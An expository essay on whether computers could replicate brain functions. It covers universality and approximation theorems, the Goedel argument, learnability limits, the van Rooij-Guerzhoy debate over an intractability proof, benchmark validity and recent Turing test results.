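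A table of one man's yes-or-no answers to every black-and-white picture of 8 by 8 pixels would take up about 2.3 million terabytes, at one bit per answer. Showing him all the pictures at a billion per second would take 585 years. For pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, the table would need about 10^77 entries, and no one could build it out of the matter in our galaxy.

The same argument applies to a whole life. If the senses can send only a limited number of distinguishable signals in a limited lifetime, then everything that could happen to a person fits on a finite list, and some table gives a response to each item. This extends Block's conversation machine to all behaviour. It is therefore almost trivial that *some* program exists, and the real issue is whether one of reasonable size does.

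Physical simulation is a much better reason than the table to think that one does. The size of a simulation depends on the amount of tissue, not on how many things the tissue might encounter. At four bytes each, the strengths of 10^15 synapses fit into 4,000 terabytes, less than a five-hundredth of the space that the table for those tiny pictures needs. A good simulation may have to store much more than one number per synapse, but it could store 500 times as much data and still be smaller than that table.

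### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

People also cite mathematical results about neural networks as proof that networks can do whatever brains do. McCulloch and Pitts published the oldest of these results in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at about the same time, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. They also assumed that the only delays that matter occur at synapses and that the connections never change.

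McCulloch and Pitts used a heat illusion as their example. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but cold if it stays there. In their model, time moves in steps. A "cold" neuron fires if the skin's cold receptor was active at both of the previous two steps. A "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. If the cold receptor is active only at step 1, the heat neuron fires at step 4. They then drew a small network that follows these rules.

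McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of simplified neurons can implement any rule that uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine facts about whether certain inputs were active a specified number of steps ago, provided the rule doesn't make a neuron fire when none of those inputs was active. Networks with loops can also respond to events indefinitely far in the past. But Piccinini points out that these networks match Turing machines only if they also have a tape to write on. Without one, for example, a fixed network can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, which a person with enough paper can do.

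The theorem guarantees that a network can compute the rule, but the rule itself may be wrong. If the cold object stays for steps 1 and 2, the cold neuron fires at step 3, as it should. But the heat neuron fires at step 5, because the cold receptor was active at step 2 but not at step 3. So the rule predicts a flash of heat whenever someone takes away an object that has felt cold for some time, and the description included no such flash.

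The proof also sets no useful limit on the size of the network. One can turn the table for the 8 by 8 pictures into a network by using a separate neuron for every picture that looks like an A, but that could take an enormous number of neurons. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that for almost every function of n yes-or-no inputs, even the smallest circuit needs roughly 2^n/n parts, or about 3 × 10^17 for 64 inputs.

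A typical function of a million inputs would need more parts to compute than the universe has atoms. The brain handles signals from about a million axons in each optic nerve using only 10^11 neurons, so its functions must be rare exceptions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a compact program, but the brain's limited number of neurons does.

### What the universal approximation theorems prove

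McCulloch and Pitts dealt with inputs that are either on or off. Modern networks take in numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel, and for these the standard result is Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. He considered networks with a single layer of N units between the input and the output:

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every unit multiplies the inputs by its weights y, adds a constant θ, and passes the total through σ, a continuous curve that approaches 0 for very low totals and 1 for very high ones. The network multiplies each unit's result by a further weight α and adds these products to give G(x). Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f and any margin of error ε, however small, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x.

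The one-input case shows why. Suppose one unit's output jumps steeply from 0 to 1 when x passes 0.3, and another's does the same at 0.4. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bump that is close to 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and close to 0 almost everywhere else. Ten bumps of different heights can roughly follow a smooth curve, like the bars of a bar chart, and a thousand can follow it closely. With 64 inputs, however, dividing each one into ten intervals produces 10^64 combinations. Many functions need far fewer units than this, but Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. It also gives no way to find the weights, because Cybenko proved it by assuming that the networks could not approximate some function and deriving a contradiction.

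A function that names objects doesn't meet the continuity requirement, because its answer has to jump from "cat" to "dog" somewhere. For such functions, Cybenko proved the weaker result that a network can be right about all but an arbitrarily small share of the possible inputs, with no guarantee about where the mistakes fall. Almost all possible arrays of pixels look like television static, and photographs make up a minute share of them, so a network could be right about 99.9999 percent of all arrays and wrong about every photograph. For a single category with a definite boundary, Cybenko was able to confine the errors to a thin strip just outside that boundary.

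Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem in the same year. Both theorems cover networks with a fixed number of inputs and no memory, but much of what a brain does depends on what happened to it earlier. An engineer can instead use the network to approximate how a brain's state changes from one moment to the next, although small errors can then build up.

The theorems still matter because they show that even when a network fails at a task, some network of its kind could represent the function. But Barron notes that adding units to reduce the approximation error also makes the weights harder to estimate from a moderate amount of data, so the right network may be hard to find even in a family that contains it.

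### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to identify something that brains can do and computers can't comes from mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms and rules is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and checkable by a machine, then there is a true sentence it can't prove. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "these axioms and rules cannot prove G". A proof of G would make G false. If the axioms and rules are consistent, no such proof exists, so G is true.

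In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a human mathematician can't be a computer. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some set of axioms and rules, so there is a sentence G that it can't prove. In his view, a human mathematician can see that G is true and so isn't that computer, and the same reasoning applies to every other computer. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate.

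Hilary Putnam had already answered an earlier version of this argument in 1960. The mathematician can prove only that G is true if the axioms and rules are consistent, and the computer can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that they are consistent. He might manage this for a page of axioms, but hardly for a program as complicated as a brain. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if we are machines, we can't know which machines we are.

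Mathematicians may also be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms he took to be truths of logic, but Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that what matters is what they could see in principle. His argument is then about an idealised mathematician. A real mathematician writes down a finite number of proofs in a lifetime, and some program would write down exactly the same ones.

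The replies leave open whether Penrose is right about physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and depends on delicate quantum states. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these states would last no more than about 10^-13 seconds, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues dispute the calculation, but few neuroscientists accept the proposal. If it is right, computers can't simulate the relevant processes.

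### Brette's objection to universality

Brette accepts the theorem of McCulloch and Pitts but denies that it shows anything about brains. A network can perform a given logical function only if somebody sets its connections to suit that function. He points out that a disorganised pile of transistors can also compute anything if someone wires it correctly, but the pile is not a computer. Nobody sets the strengths of a brain's synapses in this way, and a cat can't reprogram itself to play chess.

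This is a good objection to the claim that the brain is a programmable computer, but a much weaker one to the claim that a computer could replicate what the brain does, because an artificial network does have someone outside it to set its weights.

His point that synaptic strengths change by processes of their own doesn't matter for replication either, because a program can store the strengths alongside the voltages and update all of them at every step. Suppose a program starts a connection at a strength of 0.5, adds 0.1 whenever the neurons at both ends fire together, and lets the first neuron trigger the second on its own once the strength exceeds 0.75. After other signals have made the two fire together three times, the strength is 0.8, and the first neuron alone can trigger the second. McCulloch and Pitts argued that every network that learns has an equivalent with fixed connections,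 though they stressed that this equivalence doesn't explain how learning happens.

### Whether some functions need living tissue

Another objection is that only living matter can do some of what brains do. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar distinguishes two versions of it. Ned Block holds that consciousness requires something non-functional that biology contributes. Rosa Cao, in a 2022 paper, holds that biology matters because of what it does, and that other materials can't do the same. On Block's view, a machine could match every output of a brain and still feel nothing, so only Cao's view could count against replicating the brain's functions.

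Cao argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the limits tighten as neuroscientists discover more of what neurons do. Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of nearby cells and widens blood vessels. A silicon chip that did everything such a neuron does would also have to release the gas and respond to the chemicals that reach it. If there are enough requirements like these, perhaps only something very like a neuron could replace one.

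That is a serious problem for replacing a brain one cell at a time. It is less of a problem for a program that simulates the whole brain, because the simulated gas only has to affect simulated cells. The program won't widen real blood vessels, but it doesn't need to do that to name chairs or hold a conversation.

Cao's point could still mean that the simulation needs far more computing resources. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms, so a program that had to track each atom would need to store about a hundred billion times as many items as one that tracked synapses. A computer could then perform the function in principle, but probably never in practice.

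Peter Godfrey-Smith and Anil Seth are often cited for similar views, although both are mainly concerned with experience. Godfrey-Smith stresses the rhythms and electric fields that spread across whole brains, which a computer simulation would represent but not have. Pelczar notes that Godfrey-Smith doesn't fully commit to the view that only organisms can have minds. Seth, a neuroscientist, argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because brains evolved to keep bodies alive and one can't cleanly separate what they do from what they are made of. He also warns against assuming that consciousness comes with intelligence, so his position leaves room for machines that match human abilities without any experience.

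Fields and rhythms would matter for function if they affect when neurons fire, and some evidence suggests that fields do. A simulation would then have to include them as additional quantities. To show that computers can't perform a brain function at all, a critic would have to find something in living tissue that affects the function's outputs and that no program can approximate well enough. None of these authors has identified such a thing.

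### The claim that survives

If computers can approximate every physical process the brain depends on, then for each brain function that someone has defined, there exists a program that performs it to the accuracy the definition sets. The evidence that computers can approximate all these processes is good but not conclusive.

The claim allows a different program for each combination of function and accuracy, and a stricter accuracy may require a much larger program. The argument from scale requires one network, or one design made large enough, to perform every function, and that doesn't follow from the claim. For functions such as mood, where nobody has decided what counts as accurate, the claim isn't yet definite enough to be true or false.

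## Whether training can find what a network could compute

Even if a suitable program exists for a brain function, training can fail to find it, either because the examples fit many different functions or because finding the one they fit would take more computation than anyone could ever perform. A function is learnable if some method can find it, or something close enough to it, from a feasible amount of data and compute.

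### Ten switches and a lamp

Suppose ten switches control a lamp. Each is on or off, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings. Someone has tried 1,000 of them and recorded whether the lamp lit up. The lamp could be lit or dark for each of the other 24, so 2^24, or 16,777,216, functions from settings to results fit the record. For any untried setting, the lamp lights up under exactly half of these functions. The record therefore gives no reason to expect one result over the other, unless some functions were more likely than others to begin with.

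A faster computer could list all 16.8 million functions in a moment, but they would still split evenly. To predict anything, a learner has to favor some of the functions that fit the data over others. This preference is called its inductive bias.

One natural bias is to expect similar settings to give similar results. A learner with this bias predicts an untried setting by looking up the ten settings that differ from it by one switch and going with the majority of the results it knows. If the lamp depends only on switch 3, nine of those ten settings give the same result as the untried one, so the learner will almost certainly predict all 24 untried settings correctly. But if flipping any switch always changes whether the lamp is on, as with a stairwell light, all ten give the opposite result, and the learner will almost certainly get all 24 wrong. A learner with the opposite bias would succeed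 with the stairwell light and fail when only switch 3 matters.

Averaged over all 16.8 million functions, both learners get 12 of the 24 settings right, the same as guessing by coin toss. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible functions, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

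The AI researcher François Chollet has used the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) grants that people would do badly in a universe whose future had no simple relation to its past, but points out that we don't live in one. Human brains work well even in places natural selection never prepared them for, such as the Moon, because the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to be a useful guide.

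The theorem applies to brains as much as to machines, so it can't explain why a machine would fail to learn something a child can. An engineer needs a bias that suits the function, but it doesn't have to be the brain's. Some of a network's bias comes from its architecture, as with convolution, and some comes from the training procedure, which favors some of the functions that fit the data over others. In 2019, Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple functions before more complex ones. This tendency seems to suit many natural tasks, but nobody has shown that it suits everything a brain does.

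### Functions that are easy to run and hard to learn

A preference for short programs would be a good bias if anyone could apply it fully. Suppose some program of at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a line or two of text, computes the function. There are about 10^301 programs that short. A program that is wrong on more than 1 percent of cases has a chance of at most 0.99^70,000, or about 3 × 10^-306, of agreeing with 70,000 random examples. Even among so many programs, it is very unlikely that any with that error rate would fit all the examples. So anyone who found a short program that did fit them could trust it on new cases of the same kind.

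So 70,000 examples are enough data for such a function, but nobody can try all 10^301 programs. Fortnow (2026) notes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that if "simplest" means "with the shortest description", no algorithm can always find the simplest explanation of the data, even with unlimited time. A learner needs some shortcut, and cryptographers rely on certain functions not having one.

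The RSA cipher is an example. To encrypt the number 4 in a toy version, you cube it to get 64, divide by 33, and send the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets back a remainder of 4. Anyone may know the 33 and the cubing rule, but only the recipient knows to use the seventh power. A spy who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the 7. Real systems replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

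Suppose the spy trains a network to predict from an encrypted number whether the original was even or odd. She can make as many examples as she likes, since she can encrypt 4 herself and record that the result, 31, goes with "even". The recipient has a short program that computes this function perfectly. But if her network beat guessing by even a small margin that didn't vanish as the numbers grew, she could use its predictions to recover whole messages.

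In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this kind of reasoning to show that a method able to learn every function with a small circuit would break cryptography, as Fortnow summarises the result. The result also applies to some fairly simple neural networks. If the ciphers involved are secure, no training method could discover the behaviour of certain networks from examples of their inputs and outputs. The security of these ciphers is an assumption, though a well-tested one.

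Fortnow also considers what a model would learn from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the generator stretches 100 bits into 1,000, it can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, and a perfect model would give probability only to those. Fortnow proved that the best model that can calculate its probabilities efficiently would treat the strings almost exactly like coin tosses.

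He sees this partly as a strength, since a model that can't compute the cause of something can still represent it as chance. For a function such as producing plausible strings, that may be good enough, because no efficient test would reveal the difference. But a model that guesses can't be used to decode a particular message.

Nobody has shown that brains, without pen and paper, compute anything like a cipher. People also learn many of the brain's functions. A child learns to recognise faces and to speak from a few years of experience, so at least one feasible method of learning these functions exists, given the biases she is born with. But existing methods of training networks might not be feasible ways to learn them, and the child's learning isn't evidence about functions she didn't have to learn.

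Kearns and Valiant's result rules out a learning method that works for everything. Hassabis's conjecture that a learning algorithm can efficiently model any pattern found in nature might still be true, but only if nature, including the brain, contains no patterns of the cryptographic kind. That condition is a claim about nature, so it can't follow from the power of learning algorithms alone.

*Learning in brain and machine* (Perlovsky, 2013) argued that the computation needed for learning grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem, so a method may look capable on simple problems and fail on slightly harder ones. Perlovsky gave this as the reason faster computers had not caught up with brains. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had already trained a convolutional network to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories with far fewer mistakes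 than earlier systems. Evidently not all learning requires exponentially more computation as problems become more complex, so a critic has to show that learning the function in question does.

### A proof about human-like behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have shown that nobody can find a program that replicates human cognition as a whole using feasible resources. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they don't deny that such a program exists. They dispute the idea that machine learning will inevitably produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches people across every kind of situation.

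They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair made up of a situation *s*, described in *n* bits, and something a person did in it. A probability distribution D determines how often each pair turns up. The engineer has a limited amount of memory, so the program must be no longer than K bits. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within that limit whose behaviour A(s) satisfies

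Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s, and |B_s|/|B| is the score from choosing at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. The program has to beat that score by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would pass with a score of 1.01 percent. The engineer's probability of finding such a program may also be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

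The other conditions also favor the engineer. The data contain no errors, a program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist, and the engineer can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, building human-like AI from real data must be at least as hard.

Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives random examples that pair an n-bit string with a single bit, along with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts the bit perfectly, or no program within the limit is right more often than

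1/2 + 1/2^(n^c)

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = 1/2, this comes to about 50.1 percent. The solver has to say which is true. It looks easy to tell perfection from guesswork, but the solver sees only the examples and not the program. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

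Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the n-bit strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
2. Run the engineer's learning method on the examples, with K set equal to k.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that score is clearly above 50 percent, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

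Suppose that whenever a perfect program exists, the learning method has a 10 percent chance of finding one that is right 51 percent of the time. The chance that 100 runs all fail is 0.9^100, or less than 1 in 30,000. If no program within the limit can beat 50.1 percent, every run will fail. Testing each program on 100,000 fresh examples is enough to distinguish 51 percent from 50.1 percent. So a fast learning method would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

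"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes from its intractability proof that any system engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual tests but will differ from people in an enormous number of situations. The paper applies this conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as to the whole mind, because each ability deals with an unlimited range of situations.

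They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could feasibly model every part and feasibly join the parts, they could feasibly model the whole, which the theorem rules out. Even if the theorem is right, this shows only that modelling the parts and joining them can't both be feasible. Someone who wants a separate system for each brain function doesn't need to join them.

### Guerzhoy's reply

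Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the meaning of D changes during the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the engineer's task, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A learning method that works on human behaviour might fail on the examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which need not resemble anything a person would do. If so, the second step of the reduction fails.

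Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to contain objects and surfaces rather than random dots. A learning method can use this structure, just as the learner with the ten switches does well if only switch 3 matters.

Guerzhoy finds that the appendix to the original paper requires a learning method to work for any distribution. On that reading the proof can be valid, but it is then about learning any tractable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method is likely to do that.

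To show that something is wrong with the proof, he replaces human-like behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. The mathematics stays the same because the proof uses no facts about people. It would therefore establish that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although engineers did it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning an even simpler task, deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A beginner could write a program that learns this task.

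Van Rooij and colleagues allow that a learning method may succeed when situations are trivially simple, meaning that n is small. These examples still count against the proof because their n is large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, takes about 1.2 million bits to describe. The brightness task also remains easy however large the image becomes.

It is a common mistake to conclude that a particular case of a problem is hard because the general problem is intractable. Timetabling exams so that no pupil has two at once is intractable in general, but it is easy at a school where everyone takes the same subjects. Guerzhoy makes the same point about learning. It undermines the claim that the real problem is at least as hard as the idealised one, because van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier by providing perfect data and a low standard,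 but harder by allowing examples that no human would produce.

### What it would take to repair the proof

The first barrier Guerzhoy describes is that "human-like" needs a precise definition. Mathematicians can't prove that a distribution is hard to learn until someone has specified it, and nobody has specified the distribution of human behaviour. Saying that a computer can sample from it isn't enough, because a computer can also sample from a distribution of nonsense strings that people would hardly ever produce.

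A defender of the proof might answer that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the view that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes carrying out every possible algorithm, and some algorithms are ciphers. This is probably the most promising way to repair the proof, because it would apply the cryptographic results to something people actually do.

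Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory, so they usually write down the steps of a long calculation. A record that includes those steps may be much easier to learn from than one that gives only the question and the answer. Guerzhoy also replies that people may carry out only known algorithms or close variants of them. If the training data include code for those algorithms, a learner could use the code instead of working out the algorithm from its results.

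Leaving information out of the data can make any task impossible to learn, but this kind of impossibility is trivial. One example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a secret list of random numbers. To send 4 0 7 with the pad 9 3 5, you add each pair of digits and keep only the last digit of each sum, which gives 3 3 2. Neither a learner, however powerful, nor another person can predict the result without seeing the pad. Anyone who wants to repair the proof by pointing to a part of human behaviour has to show that this part is hard to learn for some reason other than missing information.

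A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's preference for some programs over others. A blind search for a human-like program may be hopeless, but a learner with the right biases might still find one fairly quickly, as convolutional networks did for photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never discover the right biases for general intelligence, but he knows of no proof that we can't.

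### The debate since 2024

A version of Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. The same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. They don't cite Guerzhoy and don't seem to have published an answer to his objection. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release about the article, van Rooij maintains that companies won't get close to human-level cognition even with astronomical resources.

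In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. This would explain why success with ImageNet doesn't trouble them. But their theorem can't support this distinction, because the mathematical problem in the proof doesn't separate narrow tasks from general ones. The qualification also makes their position less of an obstacle to replicating brain functions one at a time, at least for functions that someone has defined narrowly.

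Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, questions the assumption that P ≠ NP, which the theorem and similar arguments rely on. This is the unproven but widely held belief that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions are easy to check. If producing a creature with human-level language is intractable in this sense, then because physical processes on Earth produced us, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks it is easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such a coincidence.

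That dilemma is weaker than it looks. Guerzhoy himself mentions that an observation selection effect could explain the coincidence. Evolution also selected among bodies and brains in the world, whereas the engineer's problem is to learn from examples of human behaviour. Evolution could therefore have produced human intelligence even if learning it from a record of behaviour were intractable.

Intractability is also a claim about how the number of steps grows as a problem gets larger, and brains have a definite size. A method that takes 1.001^n steps counts as intractable because that number grows exponentially, but it needs only about 22,000 steps when n = 10,000. A method that takes n^100 steps is useless even when n = 10, though it counts as tractable. So a repaired theorem would still need actual numbers to show whether a particular brain function is out of reach.

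Van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Someone can be confident without a proof that training will succeed, as engineers are about many things they have tested. But that confidence has to come from experience with similar functions, so it is weaker for functions unlike any that training has already found.

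### What training needs besides compute

Guerzhoy finds that many objections to language models are about what the models can learn, including some that seem to be about what they could represent. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level language requires an internal model of how the world works. Universal approximation suggests that a large enough network could represent such a model, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether a network can learn one from text alone. That depends on the data as well as the amount of compute.

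A network can learn a function only if its training data carry information about everything the function depends on. Suppose a man accepts cake whenever he is hungry and refuses it whenever he isn't, and he is hungry on half the occasions when it is offered. If the records contain no information about his hunger, the best possible model predicts a 50% chance that he will accept, and a larger network can't improve on this. Many brain functions depend on internal states that few datasets record, such as hormone levels or how long someone has been awake, so a network trained on behaviour alone may treat their effects as chance.

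Data can also include all the relevant quantities without settling how they are related. A falling barometer reliably comes before a storm, so a network could learn from past weather records to predict storms from the needle. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, no storm follows. A model in which the needle causes storms could fit the records as well as one in which low pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm. Judea Pearl has argued that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions of this kind. Guerzhoy treats Pearl's objection to language models as another claim about learnability, since nobody has shown that networks couldn't represent such reasoning. Text contains many descriptions of interventions and their results, so a language model has more to learn from than a bare weather record. Text is probably a much poorer source for skills that people seldom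 put into words, such as catching a ball.

Compute can sometimes supply the missing data. A computer programmed with the rules of Go can learn from millions of games against itself, because the rules determine who won. Nobody has comparable rules for how a person responds to grief or a sleepless night, so those examples have to come from people.

Training also needs a signal that rewards the function. A language model's score is an average over all the text it predicts. If a skill matters for only one word in a million, and doubles the probability of the right word there, it improves the average by a millionth of a bit per word. The network will usually gain more by learning something common first. More compute, in the form of larger networks and longer training, can make rarer skills worth learning, but only if they affect the score.

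A solution is easier to find when partial success improves the score, as Thompson found when he evolved his circuit. With the stairwell light, it doesn't. Suppose there are 100 switches, only some of which are connected to the lamp, and the learner has to find out which. A guess that includes all the right switches but one is correct for exactly half the settings, no better than a guess that is completely wrong, so the score doesn't improve as the learner gets closer. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the usual way of training networks fails on problems like this once there are a few dozen inputs.

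However, the problem is tractable. Each observation shows whether an odd or even number of the connected switches are on, which makes it an equation with 100 unknowns. About 110 random observations are nearly always enough to solve the equations, and a laptop can do it in less than a second. So a function that a network fails to learn may still be learnable by a method with a more suitable bias. An engineer who recognised the stairwell pattern would know which method to use, but adding compute alone would help very little.

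Finally, the network needs an environment in which the function is useful. Training won't usually give a network that labels single photographs a memory of what it saw yesterday, because that memory wouldn't help it label them. But if a simulated animal has to search for food, starts with ten units of energy, uses one at every step and stops working at zero, then a network that keeps track of its energy will survive longer than one that doesn't. Training could then produce something that does part of what hunger does, even if nobody programmed it in.

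The environment also has to include situations where the intended function and its simpler substitutes give different results. If food always appears after ten steps, the animal can count steps and ignore its energy. Varying the time between meals would remove that shortcut, but an engineer has to know what hunger is supposed to do in order to spot it. Sleep is harder. To make training produce whatever sleep does for a brain, an engineer would have to build a world where going without sleep causes the right kind of harm, and researchers don't yet agree on what that harm is.

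## Why a replication claim needs a definition before it can be tested

An engineer who can't say what sleep does for a brain also can't tell whether a network has reproduced that function. The same problem arises with more familiar functions, such as memory. Suppose a company announces that its system has replicated human memory. A critic finds that the system can't repeat what a user told it last week, and the company replies that it meant memory for facts. A year later, the system can recite last week's conversation word for word, and the critic replies that real memory means reliving the past. Neither test changes anyone's mind, because neither side said beforehand which result would count against its position.

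The argument for defining the function first has four steps:

1. A claim is testable only if some possible result would count against it.
2. A result counts for or against a claim about a function only if we know which input the system received, under what conditions, and how to judge its output.
3. Until someone fixes the inputs, the conditions and the standard, "system S replicates function F" rules out no result.
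4. So until then, nobody can test it.

In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper made famous the idea that a claim can be tested only if some result could count against it. A determined defender can still explain away any result, for instance by blaming the equipment, and this is the usual objection to Popper's idea. But a defender who has accepted a definition needs a specific excuse that other people can check, such as a broken microphone. Without a definition of "memory", the defender can simply say that the word covers something else.

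A claim may be true even if nobody can test it. Sceptics need a definition too, because "no machine will ever replicate memory" cannot be tested until its author says what a machine would have to do to replicate memory.

A definition with the five parts already used for seeing and recognising objects is enough for a test if people agree on it before they look at the results. They can improve it afterwards, but the earlier result still stands, and any claim based on the improved definition is a new one.

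### Tests that measure something else

A test can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955 for abilities and traits that nobody can observe directly. For example, a girl who is good at arithmetic may fail an arithmetic test of long word problems because she reads slowly. Her score is accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of her arithmetic.

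Tests of whether machines are "human-like" often have this problem. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine well-known benchmarks and gave them to 117 people. The benchmarks covered subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. One item asked how supportive it is to say "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

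So a machine that answered like a typical participant would get about 70 percent on these benchmarks, and one with a perfect score would often disagree with people. Some of the disagreement may arise because participants moved sliders while the benchmarks used multiple choice. But that difference alone seems unlikely to explain why agreement on the supportiveness questions was only 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

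Ying and colleagues call performance "human-level" when it matches people's scores, and reserve "human-like" for systems that share people's errors, doubts and disagreements. They accept that copying human errors would be pointless in proving theorems. For judgements about humour or morality, which have no independent standard of correctness, they want benchmarks to compare a machine with the whole spread of human answers.

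A test can also be too small to distinguish one ability from another. Carvalho and Lampinen describe navigation studies whose virtual worlds had only about 13 locations. Planning a new route in such a small world takes so little effort that it looks the same as remembering an old one. A machine that did well there might have replicated either ability, regardless of which one the test was said to measure.

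### Conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange written messages with an interrogator, who can't see them and tries to tell which is which. The man pretends to be the woman. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The game specifies inputs, outputs and a standard for success, so a machine can be tested without a definition of thinking.

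Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran about a thousand games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators weren't just guessing, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

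The table shows how often interrogators picked each program as the human, and whether that was enough under three different standards.

| Program | Picked as the human | At least 30 percent, as in Turing's prediction | Not significantly below 50 percent | Significantly above 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | Yes | Yes | Only with online workers |
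| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Yes | Only with online workers | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Yes | Only with online workers | No |
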